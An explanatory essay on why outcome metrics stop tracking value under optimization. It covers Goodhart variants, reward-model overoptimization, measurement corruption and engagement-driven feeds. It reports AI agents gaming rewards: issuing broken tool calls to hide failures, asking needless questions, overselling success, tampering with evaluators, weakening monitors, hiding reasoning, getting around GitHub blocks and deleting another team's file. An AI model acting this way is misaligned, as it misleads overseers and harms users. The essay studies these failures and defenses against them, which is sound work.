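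This can happen even to a careful team. A team that compares candidate metrics by how often they give a clear result will tend to select those that an agent can move most within a few days, including those it can move without helping the customer. Sigerson and colleagues' experts all agreed that their platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year but can't run ordinary experiments long enough to see them.

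## Why a metric that tracks value stops tracking it under optimization

A metric can mislead even if every record is accurate and the company knows which actions raised it. Among a company's past customers, those who paid more may well have been better served. Once training rewards any action that raises payments, that pattern can weaken or reverse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

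In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. If a company tries 1,000 sales scripts and keeps the one with the highest revenue, that script is probably both good and lucky. For example, a large client may have happened to be buying that month.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization pushes the metric to values where its usual relationship to value no longer holds. Among software companies that keep 70% to 90% of their customers each year, those with higher retention may have happier customers, but a company that keeps 99.9% may have made it nearly impossible to cancel. Sometimes the relationship was always curved and only looked straight over the observed range. In other cases, a different process determines the relationship past some point.

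*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a metric and a goal rise together but the metric doesn't cause the goal. For example, customers with many uses for a program buy more add-ons and are also more satisfied. An agent that talks people into buying add-ons raises revenue without giving them more uses for the program.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, perhaps untrue, that British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a sales agent rewarded for new subscriptions could let existing customers lapse and then sign them up again. These new subscriptions would be real, unlike the false records an agent might also learn to create.

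### Selecting for luck

The regressional case has a simple formula. Let V be the true value of a script and X the error in its measured score, so the score is V + X. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected value of a script that scores m is

E[V | V + X = m] = m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the true value V and the error X both have a variance of 1, the expected true value is half the score. If the variance of the error is 4 instead, the expected true value is a fifth of the score, so a script that scores 5 has a true value of 1 on average.

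| Best of 1,000 scripts, chosen by score | Average winning score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Error variance 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Error variance 4 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

The least accurate metric gives the highest measured result. Trying more scripts still raises the winner's expected true value in all three rows, so this kind of error exaggerates the gain but doesn't reverse it.

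A company can correct its expectations by shrinking each score toward the average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this doesn't necessarily improve the choice, because the score contains no more information than before. If every score has the same error variance, the same script still ranks first. Shrinking can change the ranking if the company tested some scripts on fewer customers, because those scripts' scores should shrink more.

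### When the highest scores are mostly error

The result is much worse if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed, with some people many thousands of times as rich as the average person. Adult height is light-tailed, and no one is even ten times as tall as average.

Suppose a script's score is its value plus an error, and it scores 10. If value and error are both standard normal, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 and an error of 10, because a normal distribution makes one extreme draw far rarer than two moderately large ones. If value is still normal but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², a value of 0 and an error of 10 is over 30,000 times as likely as the even split, so the top-scoring scripts are mostly ordinary ones with huge errors.

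Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If V and X are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

As the company raises the threshold t, the expected value of the scripts that pass falls back to that of a script picked at random. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected value instead grows without limit.

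The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does not solve this. With the same 1/x² tail, a score above 1,000 occurs once in a million tries. A policy that raises that rate to once in a thousand increases its average score by more than 1, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006. If scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.11 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy tails, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence, though training might not find it.

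They tested two reward models trained on human preferences, and both seemed to have light tails. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy tails. Revenue is an obvious candidate, given how unevenly the shoppers in Lewis and Rao's data spent. If a customer orders 10,000 licenses by mistake, the agent gets an enormous reward for a worthless sale. Retention is safer in this respect because each customer counts as 0 or 1, and a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. A company could also cap the reward for any one sale, but the agent would then have no reason to prefer a large useful sale to one at the cap.

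Value and error are probably not independent in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds that the result still holds when both have light tails. It also constructs a case with heavy-tailed error where further optimization lowers true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the strong form of the law, and uses "weak" for the form where further optimization is merely useless.

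### Goods that the metric leaves out

Errors can also be systematic, because a metric omits things that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, such as profit or trust, where more of each is better. The agent's proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so a state of the world s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

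The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. If no value can fall below zero, optimizing the proxy moves the system to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The proxy rises from 6 to 14.1, but the total falls from 18 to 14.1. The total could have reached 20 on the way, with all four values at 5, so the designers might have seen real improvement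 before the decline.

The harm in this example is limited because the floors are at zero. Lower floors can make it far worse. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows this with a two-good example. If the two goods are revenue, x, and trust, y, total value is x + y, and any combination that satisfies 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 is possible. An agent that maximizes revenue alone drives trust to its floor. If the floor is 0, revenue reaches 4.25 and total value is 4.25. If the floor is −100, revenue reaches 4.32 and total value is about −95.7. The agent gives up 100 units of trust for 0.07 of revenue because its reward doesn't include trust.

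Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition, *compactness*, under which this kind of harm has no limit. Compactness means roughly that the world can't keep changing in one direction without the result becoming either infeasible or bad. When the condition holds, for any incomplete proxy and any level of harm, maximizing the proxy eventually does at least that much harm, provided an attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough.

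Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it doesn't guarantee harm when the floors are high. With a floor of 0, for example, maximizing revenue raises the total from 4 to 4.25 in a world that starts with 2 units of each good. Compactness also excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although maximizing a proxy can do damage in those cases too.

Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds if some good that the metric omits is now above its minimum, and every feasible world with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one. A world that starts with 3 units of revenue and 3 of trust meets this condition, because its total of 6 is better than anything possible without trust. By the first theorem, fully maximizing revenue must then leave people worse off than doing nothing. A weaker condition, *Minimal Balance*, requires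 only that the best feasible worlds keep some omitted good above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best outcome but may still improve on the present.

Actual Balance seems more useful for a company to check than compactness. A hospital would surely be worse off with no trust, however much it earned, while a vending machine company might not be. But the result describes only where optimization ends, and Neth acknowledges that it doesn't show how soon the decline begins. An agent with little control over trust may never reduce it to anywhere near its minimum.

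Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest regularly updating the proxy to include whichever attributes currently matter most. They prove that this improves outcomes if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates. Neth objects that it requires measuring things that were too hard to measure in the first place. Neth suggests stopping optimization when outcomes start getting worse, which requires only noticing the decline. Even that can be difficult if the damage is delayed or has several possible causes.

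### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of replies, optimized a language model against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

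They measured how far optimization had gone by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score R followed one formula when they chose the best of n replies and another when they used reinforcement learning:

best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β reflects how quickly it erodes. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, choosing the best of n would raise the gold score to a peak of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates, and the gain would fall to zero at d = 5. Chai's system chose among four replies, so d was 0.8. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

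Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model cannot explain the fall in the gold score, since they would only make gains look larger than they are. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which training produces replies unlike any the reward model learned from. Larger reward models slowed the decline. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on the training settings.

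Recent experiments show similar failures with other rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on scores from written grading criteria. On a separate medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. On a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with a proxy reward based on surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero throughout. A company that expected the true reward to rise early and then peak would have seen no such rise.

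Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so choosing by the proxy does no harm. Whether a proxy's errors do harm depends on whether they favor behaviors that training can reach.

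### Sales figures against raters' scores

None of these experiments trained a model on sales or retention, so they don't show whether outcome metrics fail later or less badly than raters' scores. There is a good argument that outcome metrics avoid one cause of the decline. A payment system, like Microsoft's database check and unlike a reward model, stays accurate however strange the agent's behavior becomes. Training an agent directly on sales should therefore not reduce sales just because the agent's behavior no longer resembles the old data.

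But a sales figure leaves out more than a rater does. A rater who reads a rude or dishonest pitch can mark it down even if no one told her to look for those faults. Revenue reflects them only if they cost the company money within the attribution window, the period in which it credits sales to the agent. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, a revenue metric includes one attribute, and the agent can sacrifice the rest to increase it. The metric can also fail without any initial period of improvement, as the Bing bug showed.

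*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that rewards based on outcomes become especially dangerous as agents become more capable, because capable agents have so many strategies available. In its hypothetical example, an agent that maintains software for a power grid is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. Outages do fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

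Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a reward that is safe for a very capable agent must contain an enormous amount of information about what people want. For a coding agent, they suggest terabytes for each safe outcome, and the reward would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the preferred ones are unattainable. The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, or only about those in the same known group. People's preferences surely have more structure than that, so the real requirement could be much smaller. The argument also applies to reward models trained on human choices between outcomes, so it isn't a reason to prefer raters to revenue. They also prove that even a reward with little information can improve on the starting point if the agent optimizes it only weakly.

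Outcome metrics probably track value for longer than raters' scores do when the main problem is a reward model misjudging unfamiliar behavior, but they may stop tracking it sooner, and do more damage, when the agent can raise the metric by sacrificing things a rater would have noticed.

### Errors that more data can fix

Companies often combine the two approaches by training a reward model to predict an outcome, as Meta did with clicks. The predicted reward can then be wrong in two ways:

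prediction − true value = (prediction − metric) + (metric − true value)

Suppose a reward model predicts that a sales pitch will earn $9 per customer. The pitch actually earns $5, and is worth only $2 to the company in the long run because some buyers will regret their purchase and leave. The prediction is $4 too high, which is *model error*. The $3 difference between what the pitch earns and its long-run value is a *metric gap*, the difference between what the company measures and what it wants.

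Fresh outcomes correct the reward model's errors. Once the agent uses the pitch, the sales records show $5, and the next reward model learns to predict $5. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final gold score by βd log k. They assume that α and β stay the same from round to round, and the formula must stop holding if the rounds become too short. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that retraining reduced overoptimization but never eliminated it, and that the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

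Collecting more data at the start helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log N, K)

where N is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that training allows. In their experiments N ranged from 600 to 300,000. If K is large enough not to matter, the formula implies that this 500-fold increase in data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

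These studies treat the gold model's score as the truth, so they can measure only model error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. In the sales example, a million more records would establish the $5 very precisely but would not change the $3 gap.

Better predictions can make the gap between a metric and what people want more harmful. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the policy's distance from its starting point grow in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. That makes sense if the labels reflect what people want. But if they reflect only sales, a more accurate reward model lets the company optimize harder for sales, at the expense of whatever the sales figure omits. Predicted revenue could still closely match actual revenue, so the company would need another measure to detect the harm, such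 as asking buyers a year later whether they were glad they bought the product.

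## How agents corrupt the measurements they are trained on

All of these failures can happen even when every record is accurate. An agent can also raise its reward by making the records inaccurate. This kind of reward hacking, called *measurement corruption*, changes the record of an outcome without changing the outcome.

Suppose the software company's support agent has to refund a double charge. The help-desk software writes a log entry based on what the agent does in the system and what the customer clicks. A training script then collects the entries, drops those it can't use and turns the rest into rewards. The script has access only to the log, not to the customer's bank account, so it can't check whether the money arrived. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model trained on live use can learn to exploit flaws at every stage of such a process, from data collection to the reward logic.

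### Four ways to break the chain

An agent can raise its measured success rate by keeping failures from being counted. Suppose the script that calculates the rate skips duplicate tickets, so that a customer who writes twice about the same problem counts once. Out of 100 tickets, the agent solves 70 and fails 30. If it learns to mark 20 of the failures as duplicates of older tickets, its success rate rises from 70% to 70/80, or 87.5%, even though it still solves only 70 tickets.

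An agent can also trigger the recorded event without achieving the result it is meant to indicate. *When AI Plays for Points* (Smith, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that earns points for closing tickets quickly and learns to close them before the customer confirms that the problem is solved. Benchmarks have a similar problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Cursor's audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. An auditor model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Those attempts passed the tests, so the score no longer measured the skill the benchmark was meant for.

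If the log depends on a person's report, the agent can influence that person. It might tell a customer that her refund is on its way and ask her to press "Resolved" so that the case can move forward. If she does, the log correctly records that she pressed it. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce found high rates of "overselling", or lying about success, in transcripts of people working with coding agents, and often found agents weakening the monitoring or review of their own work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained severe cases.

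An agent with write access to the help desk can alter the record directly, for example by changing a ticket's status from "reopened" to "resolved". *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tests for this danger in agents that develop machine-learning models. These agents can raise their reported test score by compromising the evaluation instead of improving the model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with several kinds of shortcut, including tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. The models exploited shortcuts at rates from 0% to 13.9%. In 72% of the episodes with an exploit, the model's written reasoning explicitly justified it, often as legitimate problem-solving.

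Direct alteration is the most blatant of the four and may be the easiest to catch, because most software can keep a history of who changed what. That history doesn't help when an agent talks a customer into pressing a button, because the click is genuine.

### Cursor's broken calls and needless questions

Cursor dropped cases with broken tool calls, such as a badly formed command to read a file, from the training data for its agent, Composer. As a result, Composer learned to issue broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

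A made-up example shows why this raised the agent's reward. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and a broken call scores 0 because the example is discarded. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so a broken call is better. With a 60% chance, an honest attempt averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so trying is better. A broken call therefore raises the average score only on tasks that the agent is more likely to fail than complete.

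Composer probably learned to make broken calls from its genuine attempts that failed, since the examples with broken calls were discarded. Each failed attempt at a hard task made the approach it had tried less probable. The probabilities of all its possible responses must add up to 1, so other responses, including broken calls, became more probable. Because broken calls never entered the data, training didn't make them less probable again.

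With the figures above, a broken call would earn −1 once Cursor counted it as a failure. That is less than the agent would earn on average by trying, even with a 20% chance of success. Jackson and colleagues do not say how Cursor noticed the problem.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the agent to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so a sound reward would encourage them in those cases and penalize them when the request is clear. Because of a quirk in Cursor's reward, the incentive never reversed, and the agent had reason to keep asking more and editing less without limit. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have dropped sharply without a fix. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the agent's behavior.

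Strictly speaking, only the broken calls corrupted the measurement. The user's task was likely to fail either way, and the broken call removed the failure from the data. When Composer asked a needless question, the records accurately showed that it had asked and had written no code, but the reward for that outcome was too high. Jackson and colleagues also mention models that split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. That measurement is also accurate, because the functions really are small. Better record-keeping can stop an agent from hiding failures behind broken calls, but it would not prevent needless questions. To address those, someone has to reconsider how much reward an unanswered request should receive.

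### Accounts that customers never requested

People did the same thing long before language models. Wells Fargo gave its branch staff demanding targets for selling additional products to existing customers, with a goal of eight per household. In September 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and two other authorities fined the bank $185 million. The bank's own analysis had found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit-card applications that customers might not have authorized. A wider review in 2017 raised the total to about 3.5 million accounts. These figures are estimates from patterns in the bank's data, so some of the accounts may have been genuine.

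An account opened without the customer's knowledge counts as a sale even though the customer never wanted the product. Staff also moved money from customers' existing accounts into the new ones, which made the new accounts look used, and enrolled customers in online banking with email addresses that did not belong to those customers. Checking whether new accounts held any money would therefore have been a weak safeguard, because the staff being checked could move the money.

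The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for such practices, but it kept the sales targets until after the penalties. The dismissals evidently did not stop the behavior while the targets still rewarded it. An AI agent may spread a trick more widely than employees would. Thousands of employees have to discover or copy it separately, and many refuse, but a single policy can handle all of a company's conversations, so training that makes the trick more probable does so in all of them.

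### When an agent has a reason to tamper

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyze when tampering helps an agent get reward. They define an agent as having an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. To check for such goals, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through the record to the reward, the agent has nothing to gain by changing the record. If there is such a chain, tampering may increase the agent's reward, but this can't be established from the diagram alone, because the effect along an arrow could be zero.

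For the support agent, the company wants reward to flow along this path:

reply → customer's problem → log → reward

But there is usually a shorter one:

reply → log → reward

Meta's ad writer could exploit mistakes in its reward model, but it could not change the clicks, which had already been recorded. Composer can affect the data used for its next update because that data comes from its own actions.

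Everitt and colleagues separate two kinds of tampering, changing the reward function and corrupting the information it receives. They illustrate both with a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the program initially rewards rocks by mistake. Visiting the user's square corrects this, but the agent can also change the rewards itself on other squares. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects both. In another version, the agent can cover part of its camera with fake diamonds. The help-desk examples mostly resemble the fake diamonds, because the scoring script works as written but receives bad information. Everitt and colleagues call behavior like Composer's needless questions "gaming" rather than tampering, because the agent reaches a situation that the reward function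 itself scores too highly.

One of their remedies has the agent judge all its future plans by its current reward function, so that changing the function later gains it nothing by its present standards. But in the grid world, an agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behavior avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that ignores how such changes would affect its later behavior neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. A company that wants to correct its agents would prefer the second kind, although it doesn't protect its reward function from accidental changes either.

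Everitt and colleagues suggest dealing with fake information by basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what its sensors show. An agent that has stuck a picture of a diamond on its camera still has an accurate belief about how many diamonds there are. But the reward function must then read the agent's beliefs correctly, which is difficult with a large language model. The remedies also don't solve the problem of specifying a good reward in the first place.

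These results concern agents that choose actions in order to get reward, but training can also produce tampering without that aim. If an agent happens to close a ticket too early and scores well, the update makes early closing more likely, whether or not the model represents its reward. However, there is some evidence that models do learn to take the grader into account. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that fine-tuned the model o3 on assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded, then tested what it did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favored the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed.

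Telling a model not to cheat may not help much. In a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, which Rogero reproduces, a model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts, both with the original instructions and when the prompt added "Please do not cheat." The rate was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

### Whether cheating spreads

A company might tolerate an agent that closes some tickets early, but it would worry more if learning to do so also made the agent dishonest elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of training it uses for its commercial models. According to Rogero, the study found that learning to hack drastically increased other misconduct, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual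 conversations but not from more complex tasks.

Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, worked better. During training, the developers tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that then hacks is following instructions, so training does not reward it for disobeying them. Rogero notes that researchers poorly understand why this works, and that Anthropic recommends it only in combination with other defenses. The method also has gaps. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can leave this broader misbehavior hidden until something in the context triggers it, so a model that behaves well in tests may still misbehave elsewhere.

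Other experiments suggest that how far hacking spreads depends on the model. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models on hacks that did little harm, then gave them tasks where hacking was more serious and required evading oversight. GPT-4.1's rate of hacking on those tasks rose from 23% to 50%. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, found it harder than expected to get models to learn hacking through reinforcement learning. Qwen 3 models tended not to generalise hacking from one coding problem to another, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so much more readily. If hacking barely generalises between coding problems in some models, it seems unlikely to lead to sabotage in them, though larger models could behave differently.

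Agents can also learn to cheat from one another without further training. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) describes 17 experiments on 20,111 agents from six leading models. After seeing a cheating solution that had been accepted, 94% of the coding agents cheated, and the behavior persisted on new problems. A support agent that consults earlier tickets might copy bad practices from them in the same way.

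TechCrunch reported on December 1, 2026 that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than agents from rival developers, based on the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of public tests by the safety company Gray Swan. The tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

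| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The test also counts behavior other than corrupting measurements, as in one scenario where an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

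The gap between Anthropic's older and newer models suggests that developers can reduce cheating without making a model less capable. This fits a study of cybersecurity tasks by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to CyberScoop, the researchers found no link between cheating and capability and thought that training techniques were to blame. In Rogero's review of several benchmarks, more capable models cheated more on some and less on others.

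### What the defenses cost

The simplest defense, which Cursor uses, is to count missing data as failure. This removes the reward for hiding a bad result, but it also penalizes the agent for data losses it did not cause. Suppose an agent solves 80% of 1,000 tickets and a server fault randomly erases 100 of the records. Its measured success rate falls from 80% to 72%. If records go missing more often for customers with poor internet connections, the agent also learns that those customers lower its score. A company can exempt data losses it knows were its own fault, as long as the agent can't cause or imitate them.

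Independent audits can catch false entries as well as missing ones. Smith recommends tracking repeat contacts, reviewing a sample of closed tickets and asking customers whether their problem was solved. The agent is a poor source of this information. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models in the UK study would not admit to cheating when asked.

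Audits are expensive, so a company will check only a fraction of tickets and may want to make up for that with a large penalty. Suppose a false closure earns a reward of 1, leaving the ticket open earns 0, and auditors check 5% of tickets. If each false closure they catch gets a penalty of F instead of the reward, a false closure earns 0.95 − 0.05F on average, so F has to exceed 19 before leaving the ticket open earns more. If the auditors miss half of the false closures they check, F has to exceed 39. Penalties that large and rare make the training signal very noisy, and an agent that did resolve the ticket gets the same penalty if an auditor wrongly marks the closure as false.

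Some kinds of audit also catch cheating better than others. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat and compared ways of detecting it. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective in unambiguous cases, while additional hidden tests improved detection very little. A help desk may therefore catch more cheating by reading fifty closed tickets than by adding another metric to its dashboard.

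An audit also has to be inaccessible to the agent, which becomes harder to ensure as agents become more capable. Rogero recounts that when developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, the agents tried other commands to get around the block. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely. They also point out a danger in keeping separate records. An agent that relies on the ticket log for its own work has some reason to keep it accurate, because false entries would mislead the agent too. It has no such reason to keep a separate audit log accurate if it gains access to one.

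Audits can become less reliable when an agent is trained on their results. Rogero notes that monitors that read a model's written reasoning help detect hacking, but using them in the reward can teach the model to hide its reasoning while it continues to hack. A company is therefore wise to keep some audits out of training, even though the agent then learns nothing from their findings.

Delayed confirmation is a good defense against an agent that influences the people who report. For example, a company can ask a customer two weeks after the conversation whether her refund arrived. By then she can check her bank statement and rely much less on the agent's assurances. The question should come from someone other than the agent, which could otherwise coach customers on what to reply. But a company that updates its agent as often as Cursor does will have replaced that version long before the customer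 answers. Many customers won't answer at all, and counting their silence as failure would penalize the agent when they were just too busy to reply.

Everitt and colleagues mention a more theoretical option, *decoupled feedback*, which scores hypothetical actions instead of the one the agent took. In a simple version, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out a, and the company rates q. Suppose carrying out a distorts the rating by c(a), perhaps because it breaks the rating software. The update is then

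[r(q) + c(a)] ∇ log π(q | x)

Because a and q are independent, the distortion contributes the average of c(a) times the average of ∇ log π(q | x). The second average is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. The distortion therefore adds noise but does not, on average, make tampering more probable. This protection fails if the distortion depends on which action the company is rating, as it would if the agent had altered the software to favor certain replies.

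This method is nearly impractical for outcome metrics. The company can log whether a refund arrived only if the agent issued it. To score a refund that the agent considered but did not issue, the company would have to ask a rater or a reward model to predict the outcome, and would be back to judging actions before they have consequences.

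## What optimizing for engagement did to feeds and chatbots

Social media companies have trained on outcomes for far longer than chatbot makers have. Their *recommender systems*, which choose the posts or videos each user sees, mostly optimize *engagement*, meaning actions such as clicking, watching, commenting and sharing. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten such actions, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. An engagement metric favors whatever gets a reaction, whether the system is choosing among existing posts, as a recommender does, or writing its own replies, as a chatbot does.

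### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube originally designed its suggestions to produce views. In a 2012 blog post, it acknowledged that this rewarded videos for attracting clicks even if viewers then abandoned them. That year it began to favor videos that increased the total time people spent watching, including time spent on later videos. It later made the same change to its search results.

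YouTube ranked videos mainly by expected watch time per showing, according to Tubefilter (2017), which quotes a paper by YouTube's engineers. Suppose 10% of the people shown a video with a misleading title click on it, and they watch for 30 seconds on average. A video with an accurate title gets clicks from only 4%, but they watch for five minutes on average. The misleading video gets more clicks but averages only 3 seconds of watch time per showing, compared with 12 for the accurate one.

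YouTube reported in 2021 that watch time rose immediately after the change, while views, the old metric, fell by 20%. Some video makers tried to exploit the new priorities by making shorter videos, so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, while others made longer videos to collect more watch time. YouTube warned that such tactics could backfire because it was counting the whole viewing session.

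Watch time was also a flawed metric, because people sometimes watch videos they don't value. A YouTube engineer wrote in the company's 2021 account that he had stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted watch time as "valued" only if the video got four or five. Most viewers don't answer, so the company trained a model to predict their ratings. This model is much like the reward model in RLHF, except that its raters have watched the video and can report on the experience.

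Satisfaction wasn't enough either, because a viewer may be delighted with a video that YouTube doesn't want to recommend, such as one claiming that the Earth is flat. Human evaluators now judge whether videos are misleading or potentially harmful, and another model extends their judgments to the whole site. In 2019 YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Americans then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that YouTube recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

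YouTube collects over 80 billion behavioral signals a day, yet it has twice added human opinion to its ranking, first from viewers and then from evaluators. Its help pages now list long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the system's two goals. All these figures come from YouTube itself, and they measure viewing better than they measure whether viewers benefited.

### Facebook's points for comments

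In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favor interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to poorer well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to describe a second motive in their Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

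The company measured "meaningful social interactions" with a point system. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Multipliers depended on how the people involved knew each other. An angry comment earned as many points as a friendly one of the same length. Before multipliers, a holiday photo with 20 likes and one friendly comment would score 50, while an insulting post with two likes and six angry comments would score 182.

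In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook about its new algorithm. A BuzzFeed list of remarks it attributed to nearly all white people had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care struggled. Peretti had a reason to object, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the algorithm changed. But Facebook's own data scientists were also finding that publishers and political parties had shifted toward outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

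In tests in August 2018, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, the company's main business metric. But Facebook repeatedly surveyed its users that summer, and many felt their feeds had become worse. The change did have some benefits, since users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

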